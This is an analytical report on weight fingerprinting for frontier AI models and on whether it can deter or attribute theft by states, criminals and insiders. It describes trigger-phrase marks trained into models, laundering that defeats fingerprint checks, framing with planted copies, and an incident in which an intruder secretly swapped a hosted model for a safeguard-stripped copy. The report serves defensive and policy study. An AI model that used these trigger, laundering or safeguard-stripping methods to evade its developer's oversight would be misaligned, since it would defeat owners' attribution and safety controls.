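# Whether weight fingerprinting can deter or attribute theft by sophisticated actors

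## What is a weight fingerprint, and who would steal frontier model weights?

A weight fingerprint is any feature of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that lets someone recognise the model, or a copy of it, after it has left its developer's control. Some developers add such a feature deliberately, while others record features that training produced anyway. Researchers have developed the idea mainly to protect copyright and enforce licences against companies or users who pass off someone else's model as their own. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, now also interest criminals and foreign governments, and a fingerprint might help deter or expose such thieves.

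### What a thief gets

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model produces everything it writes by doing arithmetic on these numbers and the user's text. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the combined result of all the expensive ingredients of a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the model honestly, but a thief who copies the file needs none of them.

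To run the stolen model, a thief still needs computing power, though far less than training takes, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. The architecture is hard to keep secret because, as RAND points out, it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorize, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. A thief who has both can run the model on private machines, out of reach of the developer's usage logs, filters and account bans. Weight theft differs from distillation, in which someone imitates a model by training another on its outputs, without ever having its weights.

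Model weights have leaked before. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). The French developer Mistral blamed a later leak on an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early customers. In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, and the leak became known because somebody posted the weights publicly, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

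### Planted marks and intrinsic fingerprints

The field's terminology is unsettled. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for all the methods and divides them into invasive methods, which alter the model, and intrinsic methods, which do not. This report uses "planted mark" for a feature that a developer adds deliberately (many papers call it a watermark) and "intrinsic fingerprint" for a feature that training leaves unintentionally.

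A planted mark can be a secret question with a fixed answer. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the developer makes up a key that no ordinary user would type, a scramble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and stray word fragments followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The developer then trains the model to answer that key with one set word, the Japanese for "hedgehog". The training also includes ordinary instructions and answers, because a model trained only on gibberish may start to produce it in response to other prompts. Users don't notice the mark, but a developer who suspects that a competitor's service runs on a stolen copy can type in the key and check whether the service replies with the set word.

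A mark can also be planted in the weights themselves. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write a short record of a time and a place, such as a particular data centre or server, into one layer of a model. They first encode the record with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant digits so that the record stays readable after some damage. They then spread the digits as a faint pattern over randomly chosen weights.

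The pattern can be faint because its effect adds up across many weights. Suppose it shifts each of *R* weights up or down by a small amount *γ*, in a layer whose weights have standard deviation *σ*. The shifts look like noise to anyone without the secret list of their positions and directions. Someone with the list can flip the signs so that all the shifts point the same way, then add everything up. The shifts total *Rγ*, while the ordinary values point either way at random and largely cancel, leaving only about *σ√R*. The pattern therefore stands out from the background by a factor of *γ√R/σ*, which grows as it covers more weights, even when each shift is too small to notice. Brown and colleagues set *γ* in proportion to *σ/√R* for this reason.

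Intrinsic fingerprints need no such preparation. One method in the survey by Xu and colleagues measures the spread of the numbers in each of a model's attention matrices, which govern how strongly each word affects the others. The resulting profile stays much the same when someone trains the model further, so a modified copy still resembles the original. Other methods use behaviour, such as a characteristic writing style or a tendency to make the same mistakes in the same subjects.

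Comparing two sets of weights number by number fails easily, because a thief can shuffle a model's internal units without changing its output, and further training also changes the numbers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* measured how far various models' weights were from those of Meta's Llama 2, and found that one model derived from Llama 2 was further away than three that were not. Designers of intrinsic fingerprints therefore look for quantities that stay stable under shuffling and further training. A developer can use these methods even after a model is stolen, whereas a planted mark has to be in place before the theft.

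### How someone checks for a fingerprint, and in which copy

A white-box check requires access to the suspect weights. Detecting Brown and colleagues' faint pattern or the profile of the attention matrices takes this kind of check. A black-box check requires only the ability to query a running model, which is enough for the secret question or a catalogue of typical mistakes. Some schemes, including that of Liu and colleagues, allow both. They expect an owner to use queries for a preliminary look, but to rely mainly on the white-box check after obtaining the weights through a court order or on the grey market.

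An even less demanding kind of check needs only text. Several AI companies already mark their models' text, usually with software that runs the model and skews its word choices in a pattern that a detector can pick up. This does not help after a theft because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the skew comes from the software around the model, and a thief who runs the weights with other software leaves it out. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a way to build the skew into the weights, so that a sample of text can point to the stolen model even if the developer can neither query nor inspect it.

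All of these marks could be identical in every copy of a model. A match would then show that the suspect model came from the developer's, but not which copy leaked. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of ordinary ownership checks, since a vendor can prove that a leaked model is its own without identifying the customer who leaked it. They propose planting a per-copy mark, which differs from one copy to the next.

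Their scheme suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Every customer's copy carries its own codeword, such as 31020501. Each position in the codeword has a secret trigger phrase. When a prompt opens with that phrase, small additions to the weights steer the router towards a group of experts that represents the digit in that position. The owner tries each trigger and reads off the digits, either by watching which experts the router picks or, with query access only, from shifts in the probabilities of the next word. The record of time and place that Brown and colleagues embed can similarly help tell apart copies on different servers in a developer's own data centres.

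### The thieves

Much of the technical work assumes a thief with fairly modest resources. Liu and colleagues assume one who cannot afford to train an equivalent model or distil one on a large scale, reasoning that anyone who could would have no economic incentive to steal. That is reasonable for a commercial pirate but not for a state, which may have the money and still steal to save time, or may want a specific model because of what it can do.

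The usual scale for such differences comes from a 2024 RAND report, which sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). The report also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker each can stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends both scales from weights to research know-how.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
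|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, some personal infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
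| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | One hundred people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | One thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

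"Sophisticated actors" here means OC3 to OC5, which range from insiders and organised crime to the top operations of leading states. RAND writes that a system at each of the first four security levels "can likely thwart" the attacker, but for SL5 it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Some thefts may therefore succeed whatever the developer does, which is one reason to consider measures that work after a theft.

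RAND's OC3 class includes both a disgruntled researcher and a criminal syndicate because a solid defence against either costs about the same, although the two defences share only some measures. For fingerprinting, the two are very different. An insider has a name on the payroll and perhaps a personal copy of the weights, while a syndicate may have neither. The classes also overlap in practice, since RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, and a state can use any of these to get an employee to act for it.

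The scale also measures only the ability to get the weights out, not the ability to hide or disguise them later. An organisation with a thousand specialists and a budget to match could presumably devote some of those resources to disguising them.

### From theft to penalty

Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or state carried out a theft. The fingerprinting literature often uses the word more narrowly, to mean tracing a suspect model back to its original or to a licensed copy. Such tracing can be one piece of evidence about who carried out the theft.

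*Beyond deterrence* (2023) starts from the traditional definition of deterrence, which is dissuading an aggressor by making the drawbacks or risks of an act outweigh its benefits. The article credits Glenn Snyder, writing in 1961, with distinguishing deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a good vault does.

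The distinction matters because the two depend on attribution to different degrees. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Nye (2016) argues that difficulty identifying an attacker does not hinder denial, or deterrence through taboos or "entanglement", where an attack would also hurt the attacker because its interests are tied to the victim's. Punishment, the remaining form, does require a known culprit. It also requires someone willing to act. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* ties deterrence to a credible threat and treats accountability as actually imposing consequences.

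A fingerprint stops no theft. The marked file copies as readily as an unmarked one and runs just as well, so a fingerprint can deter only through what follows. Brown and colleagues name three uses for a mark after a theft: recognising stolen models in circulation, finding out when and where the theft took place, and going to law. Finding the time and place lets a developer repair its defences, which is worth having even if no thief ever feels deterred. For a fingerprint to deter by the threat of punishment, five things have to happen in order:

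1. **The copy becomes checkable.** Someone able to test for the fingerprint must get hold of the weights, query access to the running model, or at the very least some of its text.
2. **The mark survives.** The thief may try laundering, which means changing the weights, or training a new model from them, so that the checks fail.
3. **The match convinces.** People outside the developer must accept that the resemblance is no accident and that the developer has not made a false claim to someone else's model.
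4. **The match points to someone.** It must help to identify a person, an organisation or a state, beyond showing which model or which copy got out.
5. **A costly response follows.** Whoever has the power to respond must do so, at a price to the thief that exceeds what the theft gained.

Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances of the five steps, each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, let *C* be the thief's loss from the penalty, and let *G* be the gain from the theft. A thief who weighs expected losses against gains will hold back when *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅*C* is greater than *G*. Because the chances multiply, a high chance at one step cannot make up for a near-zero chance at another. Even a mark that nobody can remove will not deter a thief who will keep the stolen copy on a closed military network. The thief also acts on its own estimates of these values, which may differ widely from the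 developer's. A penalty can also come about without a fingerprint match, through network logs or an informer, and in that case the fingerprint should be credited only with the deterrence it adds.

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* compares most hostile conduct online with ordinary crime, which governments deter imperfectly, and warns against judging it by the standard of nuclear war, where the aim is total prevention. By the standard of ordinary crime, a fingerprint would be useful even if it deterred only some thieves. Its effect may well differ between insiders and states.

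## What does a fingerprint match prove about the thief?

A fingerprint match identifies the stolen model, and therefore the victim, but not the thief. Investigators have to infer who the thief is from where the copy turned up, how it got there and what the intruders left behind on the developer's machines.

An accusation against a state involves four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **"This is our model."** A fingerprint match can establish this.
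- **"This copy left this server."** Investigators need access logs and records of network traffic, although a per-copy mark can help.
- **"This group took it."** The evidence comes from the intruders' malware, the servers they worked from and their habits.
- **"This state ordered it."** Investigators usually need intercepted communications or human sources, since code rarely reveals who gave the order.

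A match also doesn't prove that the party caught with the model was the original thief, since that party may have bought the copy or stolen it from whoever took it first. Investigators can work forward from the breached server and backward from the recovered copy, but a match alone doesn't show that the copy came from that breach. If two groups stole the same model in different years, both copies would match.

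### Is it the developer's model?

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, describes how far a piece of evidence *E* should shift belief between two explanations, *A* and *B*:

*P*(*A* | *E*) / *P*(*B* | *E*) = (*P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *B*)) × (*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*))

The last term is the odds before the evidence came in. The term before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if *A* were true than if *B* were. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

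A dispute in July 2025 shows why both halves of the ratio matter. An anonymous group compared the attention matrices of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about the correlation alone for days, until someone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

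Their own tool, also called modelDNA, checks a model's ancestry by comparing weights directly. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. A fixed rule picks the positions, so the tool samples the same ones in any two models of the same shape. It compares the sampled weights along with three broader features, such as the spread of values in each layer, and converts the results into a probability that one model descends from the other. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

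In a test on models whose publishers had documented their parentage, the tool identified the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 descendants. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

The absence of errors in 107 comparisons is encouraging, but it can't establish a very low error rate. If the true false-match rate were 2.8%, 107 comparisons would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. At that pessimistic rate, a match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 36, even if the tool never missed a real copy. The comparisons also reuse the same few models, so they amount to fewer than 107 independent trials.

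For a lightly altered copy, though, the underlying similarity scores leave much less doubt. A compressed version of one Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to its original, which is very unlikely to occur by chance, and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

### What a planted mark adds

A developer that has the suspect weights can therefore usually show copying without a planted mark. A mark is more useful when the developer can only query the model. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) trains a model on 100 ordinary news texts and later tests whether a suspect model has memorised them by comparing the probability it gives each text with the probabilities it gives slightly reworded versions. A second model, trained on similar texts, is used to correct for wording that any model would rate as likely. The test requires those probabilities but not the weights. At a threshold that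 wrongly flags up to 5% of texts that were not in the model's training data, it recognised 97 to 100% of the planted texts in unaltered copies. Chance could easily explain one flagged text, but is unlikely to explain nearly all 100.

A planted mark also makes it easier to calculate the chance of an accidental match, because the developer picks the secret at random. For example, Brown and colleagues spread a faint pattern over a layer's weights. An unrelated model's match score would exceed six standard deviations for only about one in a billion randomly chosen patterns. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the developer has to estimate the false-match rate by testing unrelated models, and there may be few of comparable size.

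If each copy's mark records a server and a date, investigators also know which access logs to read first. They may still draw the wrong conclusion from the logs, because an outsider who uses an employee's stolen password takes a copy with the employee's mark.

### Matches with an innocent explanation

Two models can match because they share an ancestor. For example, a model built on one version of Mistral's 7B model is related to the next version, so Bin Adil and Aamir left comparisons within a family out of their count of false matches. When both versions fit about equally well, the tool reports a tie.

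Model families are also difficult for other tests. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method for rejecting false claims of descent. On models from the LLaMA3 family, the method ranked a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one about 97.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.977). That is a good score, but a serious accusation should leave less room for error.

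If a frontier developer built its secret model on an earlier one whose weights it had published, a suspect model might match the secret one because its maker also started from the published weights, as the licence allowed. To account for this, the developer can subtract the published weights from both models and compare what remains. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the changes made by separate training runs point in nearly unrelated directions, so a close match between the two remainders would be strong evidence that someone copied the secret model.

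The same subtraction can estimate how much each model contributed to a merged model, which people make by blending the weights of several others. For one merge of three models, it gave proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where the maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method works only if the investigator's candidates include the models that were merged. Merging also means that someone could download a model containing stolen weights and run it without knowing about the theft. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts nearly three million model repositories, and more than 60% of its models have no documented parentage.

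Licensed copies are another source of innocent matches. A cloud provider or government customer may hold the weights lawfully, so a match on its servers isn't evidence of theft. If the copy turns up elsewhere, the licensee may have leaked it, resold it or suffered a break-in. In the Mistral leak, the company could have used a per-copy mark to identify the customer, but only the customer's own records or a confession could have identified the employee who leaked it.

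A match between weights rules out one common defence, that the holder merely imitated the model through distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ancestry tests on small models with known histories, counts two models as related only if one inherited weights from the other, so it classes distilled models as unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation.

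### One match and three suspects

Suppose investigators obtain a model from a server that a technology firm rents in State A. Before testing it, they think there is a 10% chance that it is a copy of the developer's model. Their test matches 95% of copies and one in a thousand unrelated models, so a match is 950 times as likely if the model is a copy as if it is unrelated. A match therefore raises the probability that it is a copy from 10% to about 99%.

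Three parties could have carried out the original theft: State A's intelligence service, State B's intelligence service and a criminal syndicate. The investigators consider them equally likely. The test would recognise a copy 95% of the time whoever stole it, so the likelihood ratio between any two suspects is 1, and the match is not evidence for one suspect over another.

The copy's location is slightly better evidence of who stole the model. State A's service might have given the model to a favoured domestic firm, but the syndicate might have sold it to that firm, or State A's spies might have taken it from State B. Suppose the chances of the copy reaching this server are 30% if State A was the first thief, 25% if it was the syndicate and 20% if it was State B. Multiplying each chance by the starting probability of one third, then rescaling the results to total 100%, gives the third column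 of the table.

| First thief | Before the discovery | After the match and location | After finding State A's usual malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Syndicate | 33% | 33% | 6% |
| State B | 33% | 27% | 5% |

For the last column, suppose the investigators find malware on the developer's network that they have previously seen only in State A's operations. They put the chance of finding it at 60% if State A was responsible and 5% if either of the others was. The resulting likelihood ratio of 12 helps identify the thief far more than the fingerprint's 950, because the malware is evidence of who broke in.

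All the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how easily stolen weights change hands. If the copy had turned up the day after the theft, there would have been little time for a resale or second theft, and its location would have pointed more strongly to State A. If there had been a busy black market in models, the location would have been almost no evidence of who committed the original theft.

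The firm may still have to answer for running someone else's model. A developer that only wants the service shut down may not need to know who broke in. But to deter theft, a threat has to affect the people who decide whether to steal, and they may never run the model themselves.

### How investigators trace a group and its sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks*, by Rid and Buchanan (2014), treats attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that a case is either solvable or not, and divides the work into three layers. Technical analysts study how the intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to develop competing explanations of what sort of attacker was involved. Senior analysts and political leaders then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next because the later questions are further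 from the code and logs. A fingerprint match belongs to the technical layer, so even a certain match does not make conclusions about who the attacker was, or why they acted, equally certain.

Much of the technical evidence depends on attackers' habits. They reuse code and servers to save effort, which lets investigators link one operation to another. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had also written the spying program Duqu, because the two shared modules that few others could have obtained. Working hours can also help investigators identify attackers. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, it described control servers that were inactive overnight, at weekends and over lunch, a schedule that fitted office hours in Shanghai.

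Investigators sometimes link a set of tools to an organisation by looking for an individual first. In the Putter Panda case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with an intruder's online nickname, "cpyy". Registration records connected it to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in his online albums showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a unit of the People's Liberation Army. For stolen weights, a trail like this would have to start from the break-in or from the people running the copy.

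Establishing state sponsorship usually takes a wider range of sources. Moonlight Maze, a campaign that came to light in 1998, targeted the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators could not tell from the digital traces alone who was behind it. Military intelligence staff also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

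Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can draw on enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. A developer that found its model in a foreign data centre would therefore probably need its government's help to show who ordered the theft. Even then, the result would depend on the time and skill available and on how careful the thieves had been. Much of the most convincing published evidence came from attackers' mistakes. The best-trained attackers make mistakes less often, though Rid and Buchanan expect even them to make one eventually.

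### Planted evidence

A thief can frame a rival without forging a fingerprint, by putting a copy of the stolen weights on the rival's server and tipping off the developer. The match would be genuine, so a more reliable fingerprint would only make the false accusation more convincing. An insider could similarly frame a colleague by taking a copy marked for that colleague.

The thief can add other false clues. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours easy to fake, and think a sophisticated attacker could also fake language clues, such as slang in file names or a computer's language settings. Investigators still use these clues, mainly to support conclusions they have reached by other means. Months of intercepted conversations or a well-placed informant's account would be harder to fake.

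In the example of the three suspects, framing makes the evidence more probable if State A is innocent. Suppose the syndicate or State B could have obtained State A's malware and used it as a disguise, so that the chance of finding it if either was the thief is 20% rather than 5%. State A's probability then drops from 89% to 67%. More clues may not raise it again. If one impostor could have faked the malware, the language settings and the working hours together, investigators who multiply three separate likelihood ratios will be far too confident.

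### The comparison with nuclear forensics

Nuclear forensics analyzes nuclear material to determine its origin and history, but its practitioners have long found that tracing material does not necessarily catch the thief. An investigation by the Center for Public Integrity (2015) describes three seizures of highly enriched uranium, in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. American and French scientists concluded that all three samples came from the same stockpile, and officials believed that the Mayak plant in Russia had produced it. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dated the Bulgarian sample's production to within a month of 30 October 1993.

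Prosecutors in the three countries brought cases against seven people, but officials considered them all minor members of a larger ring. The scientists had traced the material to a plant and almost to a month, but as of 2015, 16 years after the first seizure, Western governments did not know who had stolen the uranium or who held the rest of it. A US intelligence official thought it might have passed through several hands, and Russia had refused to provide information.

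Material that travels generally presents this difficulty. Kristo points out in *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics* that one country may mine nuclear material, another process it, and a smuggler divert it in a third before anyone detects it in a fourth. The National Academies' *The Emerging Science of Nuclear Forensics* describes how investigators combine the material's properties with ordinary evidence such as packaging, human fingerprints, hairs and fibres. The combination leads to the perpetrators only in lucky cases.

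Stolen weights are in one respect easier to trace than nuclear material, because the developer has the original weights on its own servers. To match nuclear material to a state, investigators need samples or production records from that state, which it may refuse to provide.

Knowing the origin of nuclear material is much more useful for assigning blame than knowing the origin of stolen weights. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the physicist Michael Levi proposed that the United States deter states from supplying terrorists by showing that, after an explosion, it could trace a bomb to the state that made its nuclear material. That state would be a possible culprit. Levi argued that retaliation against North Korea or Iran could be justified even if terrorists had stolen the material, because a state that makes nuclear weapons takes responsibility for guarding them. A fingerprint match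 traces stolen weights to the developer they were stolen from, so it doesn't identify a comparable target for a threat.

Even in the nuclear case, the response would depend on more than the laboratory result. Levi thought it unwise to retaliate against Russia for material that had leaked from its stockpiles, since Russia was not then an enemy and might strike back. He considered Pakistan perhaps the hardest case, because it was an ally whose arsenal might not be secure and whose cooperation many doubted.

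Experts also disagree about how much of the deterrent effect comes from forensics. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) concludes that a capable and visible programme helps to deter attacks and smuggling. The committee could not measure the effect, since nobody can know which attacks would otherwise have taken place. It also noted that intelligence and police work may matter at least as much as forensics in determining who was responsible. Apart from deterrence, it said, good forensics might prevent a war against the wrong country. A failed match could similarly help to clear a firm wrongly suspected of running a stolen model, provided investigators could rule out laundering.

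The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, give forensics a smaller role. They found that investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, they credit phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They expect the sponsor of a nuclear attack to be easy to find because so few states both support terrorists and have the necessary material. They also warn that officials who complain publicly about weak forensics may encourage enemies to think they could attack anonymously.

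Lieber and Press's 97% figure is a poor guide to the chance of identifying a weight thief. They found that investigators were more likely to identify the culprits when an attack had killed more people, because governments put more effort into the search. Copying a file causes no visible destruction, and the developer may not notice it. If so, a match could be the first firm sign of a theft and give a government reason to start the wider investigation that might identify the thief.

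## Would stolen weights surface where anyone could check them?

Whether anyone can test a stolen copy depends mostly on what the thief does with it. Any investigator can test the weights if the thief publishes them, but outsiders may have nothing to test if an intelligence service runs them on a closed network.

### What outsiders can see

The table sorts the main uses of stolen weights by what they expose if nothing goes wrong for the thief.

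| Use | What outsiders can see | Checks open to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The weights themselves | White-box and black-box |
| Public paid service | Answers to queries, sometimes with probabilities | Black-box |
| Component in a product | Answers that the product may have shortened or reworded | Limited black-box |
| Sale to another state | Nothing | Neither |
| Secret research | Nothing | Neither |
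| Secret cyber operations | Perhaps messages or code left on victims' computers | Neither, though a check on text may be possible |
| Secret surveillance | Nothing | Neither |

Customers of a paid service can rarely tell which model is answering them. Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models, disclosed in November 2026 that an intruder had replaced the model behind one of its DeepSeek services for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the substitute was a modified copy that refused almost nothing but scored the same on two capability benchmarks the company ran. A developer looking for its stolen model therefore needs queries more specific than benchmarks, such as a secret question with a fixed answer, and even these test only whichever model replies.

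A product such as a translation app or customer-service tool can hide more, because it may wrap each request in its own instructions and trim the reply, so the developer's secret question might never reach the model intact. The developer could extract the weights if the product ran entirely on the customer's device, but a model that fills terabytes won't fit on a phone.

A sale between states would normally happen in secret. But the seller has to convince the buyer that the weights are real, probably with a sample or a live demonstration. If the buyer were an undercover agent, either would give the developer something to test.

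If thieves use stolen weights in secret, the developer can't monitor them as it can its ordinary customers. *Anthropic Claims It Stopped Suspected Bioweapons Research Conducted With Claude* (Phelan, 2026) describes five cases of suspected biological misuse that Anthropic's threat intelligence team reported in September 2026. Those users were using Anthropic's own service. If they had run stolen weights on their own machines, the company would have had no conversations to examine.

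### Why a state might keep the model to itself

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* covers the reasons an attacker might have and what a thief would do with the model afterwards, a question most of the technical literature skips. It is a short blog post that Banerjee admits to having written hastily.

Banerjee expects that a thief would not profit from serving a stolen model to the public, because a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market. Banerjee assumes that the victim would then release its own best model and undercut the thief, but acknowledges in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy might delay this response.

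Banerjee also doesn't think a rival would learn much from the weights about building the next model. They reveal the architecture but little else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. In that case, the thief might be able to get trade secrets by asking the model for them, but an attacker who can steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets anyway.

Private use looks more attractive. A thief could train away the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee also sees value in stealing an unreleased model that substantially speeds up its developer's AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way and would find it much easier to overtake the leader.

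The cost of running a model privately would not deter a government. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price a billion tokens cost under $5,000. Even if a thief ran the model ten times less efficiently, they would cost under $50,000, compared with the $78 million that the same report gives as the reported cost of training GPT-4.

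But a state also has reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee thinks a government would be reluctant to publish a stolen American model because exposure would harm it diplomatically. Developers would also tighten their security after discovering a theft, so an attacker who reveals a theft may lose the chance to steal again. Banerjee points out that the victim could easily recognise a model that a state released or served publicly, for instance if the victim had trained it before the theft to respond to a secret passphrase. Such a fingerprint gives a thief another reason to keep the model hidden.

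The value of secrecy also depends on what a thief could get without stealing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who see China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, closing the capability gap with the United States. The smaller the gap, the less a thief gains by stealing a model that is already on sale. But after Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of about 40 companies in April 2026, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that the incentive to steal the company's weights had risen significantly. Both developments mean that a larger share of the models worth stealing are ones a state would want to use in secret.

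### Thieves with a reason to show the model

Banerjee's reasoning fits a state that already has an AI programme or an intelligence service able to use the model, but it fits some other thieves badly.

Ideological leakers want the public to have the weights, so they would publish all of them. Banerjee thinks activists might do this where states would not. However, a government could publish a model through an invented activist to damage a foreign company's business. The developer would recognise its model but not know that a government was behind the release.

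Criminals have little use for faster AI research, and Banerjee's argument about prices applies less to them. A criminal service could charge for work that legitimate companies refuse to do, so it wouldn't have to match their prices. It would need customers, so an investigator could buy an account and run a black-box check. But criminals can already strip the safeguards from free models, as someone had done with the publicly available weights that the intruder at Prime Intellect used. Stolen weights would be worth the trouble only if they were considerably better than free ones.

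A gang might prefer to extort the developer by threatening to publish the weights. It would probably have to send a sample to prove it had them. The developer could compare the sample directly with its own files, and would need a designed fingerprint only if the gang had altered the weights.

Resale is harder to judge. Banerjee imagines states paying $100 million or more for a stolen model but doubts that the weights would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind. The likely buyers are countries competing to build the most advanced AI, and they have the same reasons for secrecy as the thief. But each sale adds another organisation that could lose the weights, resell them or talk.

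A firm that wants to sell a product is the clearest exception. Banerjee assumes that the thief and the developer would compete for the same customers, but a firm might sell in a country the developer does not serve, or have a government subsidy to cover its losses. The firm would probably pass the stolen model off as its own, through a paid service or by openly releasing a derivative. The developer could then check the model, and the firm would risk losing sales and its reputation.

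The inequality for deterrence from the first section can cover both the firm and the state if it treats hidden and open use separately. Let *H* be what a thief gains from using the model in secret, and *V* the extra gain from using it openly. Let *q*ₕ and *q*ₒ be the chances that hidden and open use lead to a penalty, each found by multiplying the chances of the five steps. With a penalty of *C*, the two options are worth:

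- hidden use: *H* − *q*ₕ*C*
- open use: *H* + *V* − *q*ₒ*C*

The threat of punishment prevents the theft only if the state would expect to lose from both open and secret use. Suppose a state would gain 100 from using the model secretly or 150 from using it openly, and would lose 400 if punished. If open use leads to punishment half the time and secret use 2% of the time, open use is worth −50 on average and secret use is worth 92, so the state would steal the model and use it secretly. To prevent that by punishment alone, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000.

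A firm that gains 50 from open use and nothing from secret use would lose money either way, given the same penalty and the same chances, so it does not steal. These invented numbers show how the same fingerprint can prevent theft by a firm but only change what a state does after stealing the weights. That change still has some value, since the developer doesn't have to compete with its own model.

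### Leaks that announce themselves

In the best-known leak of a major model, the weights surfaced publicly and nobody needed a fingerprint to identify them. Meta made LLaMA available in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. The news site CyberScoop found that someone had proposed adding a link to the leaked files on Meta's code-sharing page. Vice, quoted in Fortune (2023), described the episode as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

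The people sharing LLaMA told everyone what it was, since that was why others wanted it. Nobody had disguised the files, and Meta could compare them with the originals, so it would have learned nothing new from a mark identical in every copy. Meta didn't know which recipient had leaked the model, and only a different mark in each copy could have helped identify them.

A fingerprint is more useful when someone announces a leak that may be fake. By 1 November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, was offering in *numbat* what the user described as an unreleased Anthropic model, copied before training finished. According to the description, the model has about 14 trillion weights, split across 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. In it, burner22 lists only the first file and promises the rest.

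The uploader's evidence is weak. The name "numbat" appears in Anthropic source code that leaked in March 2026, but anyone who had read that code could have borrowed it. The uploader also notes that the file sizes match the index and that the numbers follow the rules of their compressed format, but someone could pass both tests by filling the files with correctly formatted random numbers.
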